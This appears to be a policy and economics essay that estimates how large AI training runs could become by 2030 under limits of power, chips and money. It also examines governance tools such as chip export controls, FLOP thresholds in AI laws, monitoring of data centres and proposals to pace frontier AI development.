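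Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute used in the largest known run grew a little over fourfold a year. On the old trend, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 900 times as much compute as Grok 4. But they also expected progress to come more from better algorithms and specialised applications than from scale, and that prediction has held up less well. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. The largest model they described ran on 4,480 GPUs, and Meta has since tested training on 98,000.

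Epoch AI's study of August 2024 started from the slower trend, fourfold a year, and asked whether supply could support it until 2030. For power, the researchers put the capacity of all US data centres at 40 gigawatts and projected 90 by 2030, at 15% growth a year. Ordinary computing would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. They guessed that the best-supplied company would get a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run, so

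30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW.

The chip forecast assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster. Its median was 100 million H100 equivalents available for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
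| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30–1e32 |

Data has by far the widest range, mainly because it is unclear how much images, video and audio can add to text.

Epoch's researchers gave each input a probability distribution and correlated some of them, so that fast growth in power usually went with fast growth in chips. They found that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. The largest runs of 2024 would also reach about that size by 2030 if they grew fourfold each year, so the researchers concluded that this trend could continue for the rest of the decade.

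### Why analysts now name silicon

In 2024, Epoch found that power was the tightest limit, partly because it assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. That assumption proved too cautious. Epoch's central projection was that US data centres of all kinds would grow by 50 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, but Cleanview already counts 58 gigawatts under construction. Developers built their own generators instead of waiting for the grid.

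Chip production has grown about as fast as Epoch expected. Its assumptions imply that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. Power supply, however, beat the forecast, and by 2026 analysts such as Patel were naming memory, 3 nm wafers and cleanrooms as the main constraints. Epoch had partly anticipated this in its 2024 study, which called power more "malleable" than chip supply because many companies can build power plants and very few can make advanced chips.

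The forecast's weakest number is the share of compute that goes to one run. Epoch assumed a single run could use 26% of the AI power capacity in the United States and a similar share of the world's chips. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, put the actual share at about 2.5% of installed capacity. The two figures are compatible because the 2024 study estimated what a determined developer could do. A developer with customers to serve and experiments to run will not put 80% of its chips into one model, so any estimate of what will happen needs a lower share.

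According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining runs stopped growing for a while partly because AI companies ran out of GPUs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the time, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. The other reason was that developers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, mainly reinforcement learning.

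### A new estimate for 2030

Consider a run that starts at the beginning of 2030 and lasts 150 days. Suppose it turns 35% of its chips' rated speed into useful training after all losses, and count each H100e as 1e15 FLOP/s. Every million H100e then contributes

1e6 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 1.3e7 seconds ≈ 4.5e27 FLOP.

What remains is to estimate how many H100e the run can get, which depends on power, chips and money.

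Eight gigawatts is still a reasonable central figure for power. The largest planned site will have under 3 gigawatts in 2028, including cooling, so a developer would need either a much larger campus or several linked ones. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. On that trend, one site would pass 8 gigawatts in 2029 and reach about 17, including cooling, by the start of 2030. If a gigawatt can power 3 million H100e by then, 8 gigawatts could power 24 million, and the training run would reach 1.1e29 FLOP. With 4 million H100e per gigawatt, slightly more than efficiency gains of 40% a year would give, it would reach 1.5e29 FLOP.

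The world will buy AI chips equivalent to about 33 million H100s (H100e) in 2026. If spending and chip performance per dollar each rise 30% a year, sales in H100e will grow 1.7-fold a year, and about 320 million H100e will be running at the start of 2030, allowing three months for installation. If one developer has 15% of them and uses a third of its chips for one training run, that run will use 5% of the world's chips, twice the share in 2025. That is 16 million H100e, which would provide 7e28 FLOP for the run.

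Building 8 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt costs $400 billion. The cost per gigawatt should hold roughly steady, because the price and the power use of each unit of compute are falling at similar rates. A developer doesn't have to charge the full cost of a site to one training run, since the equipment lasts for years. At Patel's rents of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, 150 days on 8 gigawatts costs $33 billion to $43 billion. But the developer also has to pay for the rest of its fleet. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. If a leading developer spends five times as much in 2030, it can rent 21 gigawatts at $12 billion per gigawatt. A run that uses a third of that would have 7 gigawatts, or 21 million H100e, which gives 9e28 FLOP.

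| Limit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3 GW: 4e28 | 8 GW: 1.1e29 | 17 GW: 2.9e29 |
| Chips | 2.5% of 200 million H100e: 2e28 | 5% of 320 million: 7e28 | 10% of 680 million: 3.1e29 |
| Money | $100 billion a year: 3e28 | $250 billion: 9e28 | $500 billion: 2.4e29 |

For power and money, the low column uses 2.7 million H100e per gigawatt and the high column uses 3.8 million. For chips, spending stays flat from 2026 on in the low column, while sales grow 2.5-fold a year in the high column, as they have since 2024.

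The chip figure, 7e28, is the lowest of the central estimates. I would not read much into that order, because the three figures differ by a factor of 1.5 while each is uncertain by a factor of several in either direction. Because the figures are so close, extra supply of any one input adds little. Doubling the number of chips would raise the result by only 30% before money became the limit, and doubling the power supply would not raise it at all.

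Some inputs multiply all three rows, and these move the answer most.

| Change to the central case | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 7e28 |
| Power for the run doubles to 16 GW | 7e28 |
| Chips for the run double to 32 million H100e | 9e28 |
| The developer trains in 8-bit numbers | 1.5e29 |
| The run lasts a full year | 1.8e29 |
| Only 14% of rated speed goes into training, as for Beam | 3e28 |

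Epoch's 2024 forecast assumed 8-bit training. With the same assumption, the central estimate here is 1.5e29, close to Epoch's 2e29. The agreement is partly luck, because this estimate assumes more chips and power worldwide but a smaller share of them used in one run, and these differences offset each other.

How long developers will let a training run last is hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year. They would reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would lose that factor of 1.4, falling from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

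There is a reason to stop well before a year. A longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods, and Epoch AI models this trade-off using trends in hardware, algorithms and budgets. In a simplified version without budgets, chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and the benefit of a run lasting L years is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is highest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and chips 1.3-fold, g is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months. If progress were half as fast, it would be sixteen months. So a slowdown would itself make longer runs worthwhile, which would offset some of the lost growth.

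### The case for a slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world's supply of AI chips only while there is capacity left to take over from others. An Epoch AI analysis (You, May 2026) shows how soon that capacity could run out. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

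The headroom may run out sooner than that. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI finds for recent chip sales, the two companies' share would double in eighteen months, and they would need every AI chip in the world by about mid-2029. Their growth will slow before then.

To keep growing fourfold a year past that point, they would need industry-wide capital spending to more than double every year, by You's estimate, or roughly triple if chips become only 30% more cost-effective each year. At the tripling rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, about 8% of current world output. You thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

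Money may also bind long before the supply of EUV tools does. Making 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year would take only half the tools expected by 2030, but building the data centres for them would cost about $5 trillion a year.

The largest training run has more room to grow than a company's fleet, because it starts from about 2.5% of installed capacity. *AI in 2030* puts growth at four- to fivefold a year for training compute and 2.3-fold for installed capacity, so the largest run's share would roughly double each year, to about 20% in 2028 and 40% in 2029. No developer is likely to have 40% of the world's chips free for one model, so on these numbers the largest run's growth also has to slow around 2028 or 2029.

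Nesov (2025) reached a similar date by looking at cost in *Slowdown After 2028*. He compared the systems that developers used or planned for training: about 24,000 A100s in 2022, 100,000 H100s in 2024, and 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene in 2026. Their total speed grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew only 1.4-fold a year, so the rest came from spending. A system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If the trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable.

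The $140 billion system could complete a training run of about 5e28 FLOP. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as compute per dollar. Training systems would be about 2,000 times as fast in 2028 as in 2022, but another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov expects natural text to run short at about the same time, partly because sparse models need several times as much data per active parameter as dense ones.

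His cost trend has held up so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price or Patel's $50 billion, Fairwater Wisconsin will cost $86 billion to $113 billion when it reaches its planned size in 2028, not far below $140 billion.

Growth may also slow even if investors have the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once to a technology with uncertain returns. They will fund one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Larger expansions take longer. Renting GPUs takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, a large data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about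 a year to the lead time. A trillion-dollar fleet that OpenAI would have reached around 2030 if the trend continued would then arrive around 2035.

There is little sign of this yet. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument in 2025, and the company then planned to triple it in 2026. Investors seem willing to fund the next expansion before they know whether the last one was worthwhile, and suppliers have signed contracts years ahead. Epoch also acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

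### What could keep compute growing

The obvious reply to the argument about cost is that revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than capacity to serve them. A developer in that position can afford more chips, and so can the cloud companies it rents from. If AI could do most human work, AI companies could earn a share of the roughly $60 trillion the world pays in wages each year, and Epoch AI argues that investing trillions of dollars would then make sense.

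But serving paying customers also takes chips. When demand exceeds supply, a gigawatt used to serve them earns more than it could be expected to earn if used for training, at least in the short term. Fast revenue growth could therefore increase total compute while reducing the share used for training.

Commenters on Nesov's essay thought he had overstated the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink if demand stopped growing, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 62% cut, which would happen only once, would shorten the 22 years needed for the next 2,000-fold increase by less than three years.

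Another commenter preferred to count chips instead of dollars. Chip production might keep growing 1.3-fold a year and the performance of a given area of silicon 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, compared with Nesov's 1.4-fold. After ten years, it would have grown 85-fold instead of 29-fold. Both rates are far below the present one, so the disagreement is mainly about how much growth will slow.

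Slower growth also doesn't mean a halt, as You stresses. The stock of chips would keep growing for years on flat spending, and even a fleet that didn't grow could train new models. The 21 gigawatts in the central estimate would power up to 62 million H100e, which at 35% of rated speed could do 7e29 FLOP in a year. That is enough for several training runs of the size in the central estimate, with most of the fleet free for customers and experiments.

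### What slower growth would do to capability forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capability extend a trend from a period when compute was growing very fast. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow has to decide how much of that trend to keep.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model one such trend in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially over roughly the same years.

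The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is an algorithmic multiplier that shows how much further each FLOP goes with better methods. F is a function that turns the product into a time horizon. In the second equation, β is above zero, which means that each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last. Algorithms can then improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing, and after a while

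growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If experiments and training each take a fixed share of compute, A and C both grow in proportion to the total. Since the time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially at steady rates, F must be a power law, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Halving the exponential growth rate of compute, from fourfold a year to twofold, would make the time horizon double every 14 months instead of every seven.

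Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute keeps growing at about the past rate until 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. The dates depend on a trend measured up to 2025, so the lengths of the delays are more informative than the dates.

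The same rule applies to Nesov's slowdown, from 3.55-fold growth a year to 1.4-fold, if the size of training systems is a fair guide to total research compute. The doubling time for task length would rise from 7 months to about 26, so six doublings, a 64-fold increase, would take 13 years instead of three and a half.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share the same algorithms. Under a power law, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A common slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models whose compute had not been used in the best proportions. The trend flattened slightly for the largest models, which would mean smaller gains from further compute.

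This is decent evidence for the first equation but no evidence for the second, since comparing models that share the same algorithms cannot show what makes algorithms improve. The historical record doesn't settle that question either, because the number of researchers grew along with compute.

A slowdown in compute growth could also take two or three years to show up in new models. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have.

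### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Effective compute, the product of A and C in the model, is the amount of compute a developer using the older methods would need for the same result. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold, so forecasts that count only chips leave out a large part of progress. The think tank CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's within the expected limits on cost and hardware. A run of 7e28 FLOP would use 3,500 times GPT-4's actual compute. To reach a million, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 300, which would take four and a half years at 3.5-fold a year.

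How badly a compute slowdown hurts depends on whether algorithms keep improving at that rate. The table compares two extremes. In one, algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. In the other, its growth rate falls by the same proportion as compute's, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute if algorithms are unaffected | Effective compute if algorithms slow in proportion |
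|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17.5-fold | 17.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 10.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 4.9-fold | 1.8-fold |

The choice makes a modest difference at threefold growth, the central estimate for 2030. At 1.4-fold growth, progress is either still fast or nearly stopped by recent standards, depending on the choice.

Progress in training methods may depend on compute because of how researchers find improvements. They can rarely predict from theory whether a new method will work, so they train one model with it and one without. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the tests have to grow with the models. Epoch AI expects that a developer short of compute would run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. It also says that the most important innovations have been ways to use more compute, which are worth less if compute stops growing.

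The 2030 estimate involves the same trade-off. A developer can use a larger share of its chips for one training run only by taking them from customers or from the experiments that would make the next run more efficient.

But a shortage of compute also gives researchers a stronger reason to get more out of each experiment. The commenter who expected a delay until 2031 or 2032 also guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. That is slower than the model implies, since Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth within months, at least while compute is growing as fast as it is now.

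Algorithmic progress also depends on researchers, but the main version of the model leaves them out, so it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let progress depend on both experiments and research labour. If the two count equally, and compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year while labour keeps growing fivefold, algorithms would still improve about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 1.3-fold if labour slowed as well.

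No company can increase its research staff fivefold every year, so research labour could grow that fast only if AI systems did most of the research. Running those systems would take chips away from the experiments they design.

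## What do these limits mean for governing AI compute?

A government that wants to slow or steer AI development can regulate chips more easily than any other input, because few companies make them and nobody can copy them over the internet. Electricity use shows where large sites are but little about what their chips do. Legal limits set in FLOP apply to the wrong models after a few years, as compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Even a complete halt to new chips could take a year or more to slow the largest training runs, because developers could give those runs more of the chips they already have.

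### Why compute is easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the now-standard case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is detectable, since training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning a seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, while anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because chips and operations per second are easy to count. And a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, dominate its supply chain. The ratings in the table are their own judgements.

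| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Controls on compute are most useful for governing training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a cluster of a few GPUs can run a copy. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most powerful AI.) The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so copies are easy to hide, and a country would find it very hard to prove to a rival that it had deleted them all.

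Sastry and colleagues also see limits to their argument. A specialised model, such as one for military use, can be dangerous with little compute. Rules on chips can expose trade secrets and private data and concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and controlling compute only where a risk justifies acting before any harm occurs.

### Controlling chips, memory and tools

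The United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them since October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to more tools, slower chips and more countries because it had seen Chinese buyers get restricted items through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the restrictions. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China.

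A ban on chips takes effect at once, but chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle. A ban on EUV tools is much harder to evade, because shipping each tool takes several planes and ASML has to reassemble it at the customer's site. However, it affects chip output only years later, when the factories that needed the tools would have opened.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance treated renting out computing capacity as a service outside the export rules. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires exporters of advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered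 in China or some 20 other restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exporters are presumed to know this if the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of 750. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would need well over two years to do the 2e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, so a Chinese developer that stays below the limit can't train a frontier model on chips rented from one data centre or a group of linked ones.

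The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that later starts selling restricted amounts of computing to such customers needs a licence at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The earlier rules already covered about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). US-headquartered recipients in the five new countries are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Factories and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status.

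It is unclear whether the department has the legal authority for this. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

American policy has also changed direction several times. The new rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule would have capped chip exports to most countries and blocked the largest data centres in much of the world, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. In March it withdrew a draft that would have required even close allies to invest in US data centres in return for large numbers of chips, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting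 AI Chips* (2026).

### What limits China's output

China makes few AI chips by world standards. Epoch AI's figure of 600,000 Ascend 910Cs implies that Huawei produced roughly 0.5 million H100e in 2025, about 4% of world sales. The lowest outside estimate for that chip would put the total closer to 0.3 million. Because analysts disagree this much even about past output, forecasts of China's production deserve little confidence.

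Without EUV tools, Chinese factories print the finest layers with older deep-ultraviolet machines, in several exposures instead of one. This works for 7 nm chips, but each wafer spends longer in the machines, and every extra step can add defects. In the simple yield model, with one defect per 20 cm², 67% of 8 cm² dies work. If the extra steps doubled the number of defects, only 45% would work, and a factory would need half as many wafers again for the same output. (This is an illustration, since Chinese foundries don't publish their yields.)

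Memory may be the tighter limit in the short run. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and US rules have restricted its export to China for two years. Huawei therefore depends on old stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese memory makers, which started making HBM years after their rivals. Chips made on older processes also use more electricity for the same work, but that matters less in China, where advanced chips are scarcer than power.

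### Do export controls work?

Only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China. Chinese cloud companies have money and access to electricity, so without the export controls they would probably have bought much more.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek built models that came close to American ones at lower cost, many people took this as a sign that US export controls on chips had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it made the controls more important. His argument has some logic, because better algorithms make every chip more productive, and the country with more chips gains more from them. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits if they have fewer chips.

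The main argument against the controls is that they guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. A developer that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and its money pays for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing compute. Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that China is working on every layer of AI, from chips to models and applications. But he also mentions a national AI plan from 2017, five years before the US chip controls, so the controls can't be the only reason for this effort.

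Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought or made without the controls, so evidence of their effect will stay indirect. The controls matter most if AI becomes decisive before China can make enough chips of its own, and least if the contest lasts for decades. They also matter less if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly to improve the rest of the economy, since running existing models takes fewer advanced chips than training new frontier models.

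### What a site's electricity use reveals

A large data centre is hard to hide. The developer needs building permits, a grid connection or its own generators, and often air-pollution permits. Satellites can also photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. The IEA and Epoch AI already track large sites this way. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use the same kind of evidence to check compliance with international agreements.

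A government can also attach conditions to a grid connection. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how the Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their maximum demand, as well as new renewable supply. Ireland was protecting its grid, but a government could use the same authority to demand information about chips. Most developers answered the questions that came with the Texas pause, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use.

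Power use is a poor guide to what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Training causes swings in power use that might distinguish it from serving customers, but batteries smooth these out, and in reinforcement learning most chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

Smaller runs may go unnoticed. The table's assumptions are 100 days at 35% utilisation, about 1 kilowatt of site power per H100e, and Patel's cost of $1.40 per H100-hour.

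| Training run | Chips (H100e) | Site power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 3,300 | 3.3 MW | $11 million |
| 1e26 FLOP | 33,000 | 33 MW | $110 million |
| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 165,000 | 165 MW | $560 million |

A run of 1e26 FLOP would fit in an ordinary data centre that draws well below 75 megawatts, the threshold at which the Texas pause applied. Power data can therefore show which companies and countries could train the very largest models, but inspectors would need access to the site or its records to know what anyone trained.

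### Fixed lines in FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 1e26 FLOP, and its full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4's training compute was above the EU threshold but below California's, and Grok 4's was above both.

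As compute gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold. In 2026, a budget of $30 million for a final training run buys 2.7e25 FLOP. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, the same budget will buy more than 1e26 FLOP in 2031. If the budget also doubles every year, the developer will pass 1e26 FLOP in early 2028. Rising GPU rental prices have interrupted this trend, but probably only for as long as the shortage lasts.

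Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let capable models be trained with less compute than the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and Whitfill and colleagues use a factor of 3.5. The table starts from a model that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly improvement | Time until 1e25 FLOP is enough | Chips needed in two years (H100e, for 100 days) |
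|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3,700 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 2,700 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 9 |

The last row mainly shows how much the estimates disagree, since improvement that fast is unlikely to last two years. But even at 3.5-fold a year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 1e26 to about 8e24 within two years to keep covering equally capable models. With cheaper chips, a training run of that size would then cost about $5 million, so the rules would cover many small developers. Barnett therefore wants to restrict some AI research as well as compute, but admits that research restrictions may be hard to enforce.

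Reinforcement learning makes a model's total training compute hard to measure. Both laws count the compute used in this stage, but developers and regulators have to agree on how to measure it. Reflection's Beam used 3.6e24 FLOP for pretraining and 294,000 GPU-days for reinforcement learning. If the chips averaged 5% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, the total is about 6.5e24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If they averaged 12%, the total is about 1.05e25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

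Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. A reasoning model can do better by working longer on each problem, so its training compute understates what it can do. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous results take so much computing that only large, monitored clusters can produce them.

Anthropic proposed rules in June 2026 that combine a compute threshold with financial ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would cover developers that train models with more than 1e25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, including any that train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic wants to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the FLOP threshold with capability tests. A practical advantage of FLOP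 is that developers can estimate it before training starts, while capability tests need a model to test.

### Links between chips and between sites

The US chip rule of 2022 covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip with slow links seemed much less useful for large training runs, so the rule could leave it on the market for other purposes.

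Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links between chips. They were still good enough for training large models, because engineers can work around slow links. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3 model on H800s.

In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced its test of interconnect speed with one of performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The new test stops designers from avoiding a limit on total processing performance by selling many small chips that together do the work of a large one.

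Limits on the size of one cluster have a similar weakness. Barnett's plan would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, but if developers can train one model over many sites, each site can stay below the limit. The US rule of 2026 addresses this by counting the capacity of linked sites together when they work as one, which works where the regulator knows about the sites and their customers. For clusters that nobody monitors, Barnett suggests limiting memory or lowering the size limit, but the latter would also mean inspecting many more ordinary computer rooms. So far, training over the public internet has reached only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so this is mainly a problem for later years.

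### Which pacing proposals act on compute?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies (by the think tank IFP's count) called on the US government to help build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Several detailed proposals followed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how companies use the compute they have. In a temporary pause, a company could use its chips only to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting rule would require a company to reserve, for example, 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results it must publish. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, and another would cap the risk that independent assessors estimate. Auditors with access similar to employees' would check compliance.

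*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among democratic countries, then global coordination. Amodei describes the goal as slower AI progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chips and chipmaking tools for China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for a law, including "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

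| Proposal | What it limits | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, pause | All uses except serving customers | Direct, on its use |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | The share left for capability research | Direct, on its use |
| AI Futures Project, older models only | Which AI models help with research | None |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Estimated risk | Indirect |
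| Barnett | Size of runs and clusters, unmonitored chips | Direct, on use and location |
| Amodei | The rate of AI progress | Mainly through export controls on China |

Rules on the use of compute could slow research within weeks, but a fixed percentage limit would restrict research less as fleets grow. The 70% and 25% minimums leave 5% of compute for capability research, compared with the half that OpenAI gave to research and development in 2025. If a developer's fleet grows fourfold a year, 5% of it will equal half of today's fleet in 20 months. To keep restricting research, a rule would have to cap the absolute amount of research compute or lower the percentage every year.

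### How soon a limit on new chips would bite

If all sales of AI chips stopped at the end of 2026, when the world will have a little over 50 million H100e, a developer with OpenAI's 11% share would have about 5.5 million. Using a third of them for one 150-day run, it would reach 8e27 FLOP, 16 times the estimate for Grok 4. Using all of them, it would reach 2.5e28 FLOP, enough for training compute to keep growing fivefold a year until late 2027. Training for a full year would extend that to about mid-2028. A halt at the factories would take even longer to limit training, because chips already in production would keep arriving for months.

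A government might instead hold sales at their 2026 level. The world's stock would then be 22% smaller at the end of 2027 than if sales grew 1.7-fold a year (83 million H100e instead of 106 million), and 59% smaller at the end of 2029. A cap on production would therefore take several years to have a large effect and would be of little use in an emergency. It would also be easier to enforce than a search for existing chips, because inspectors would only have to watch a few factories.

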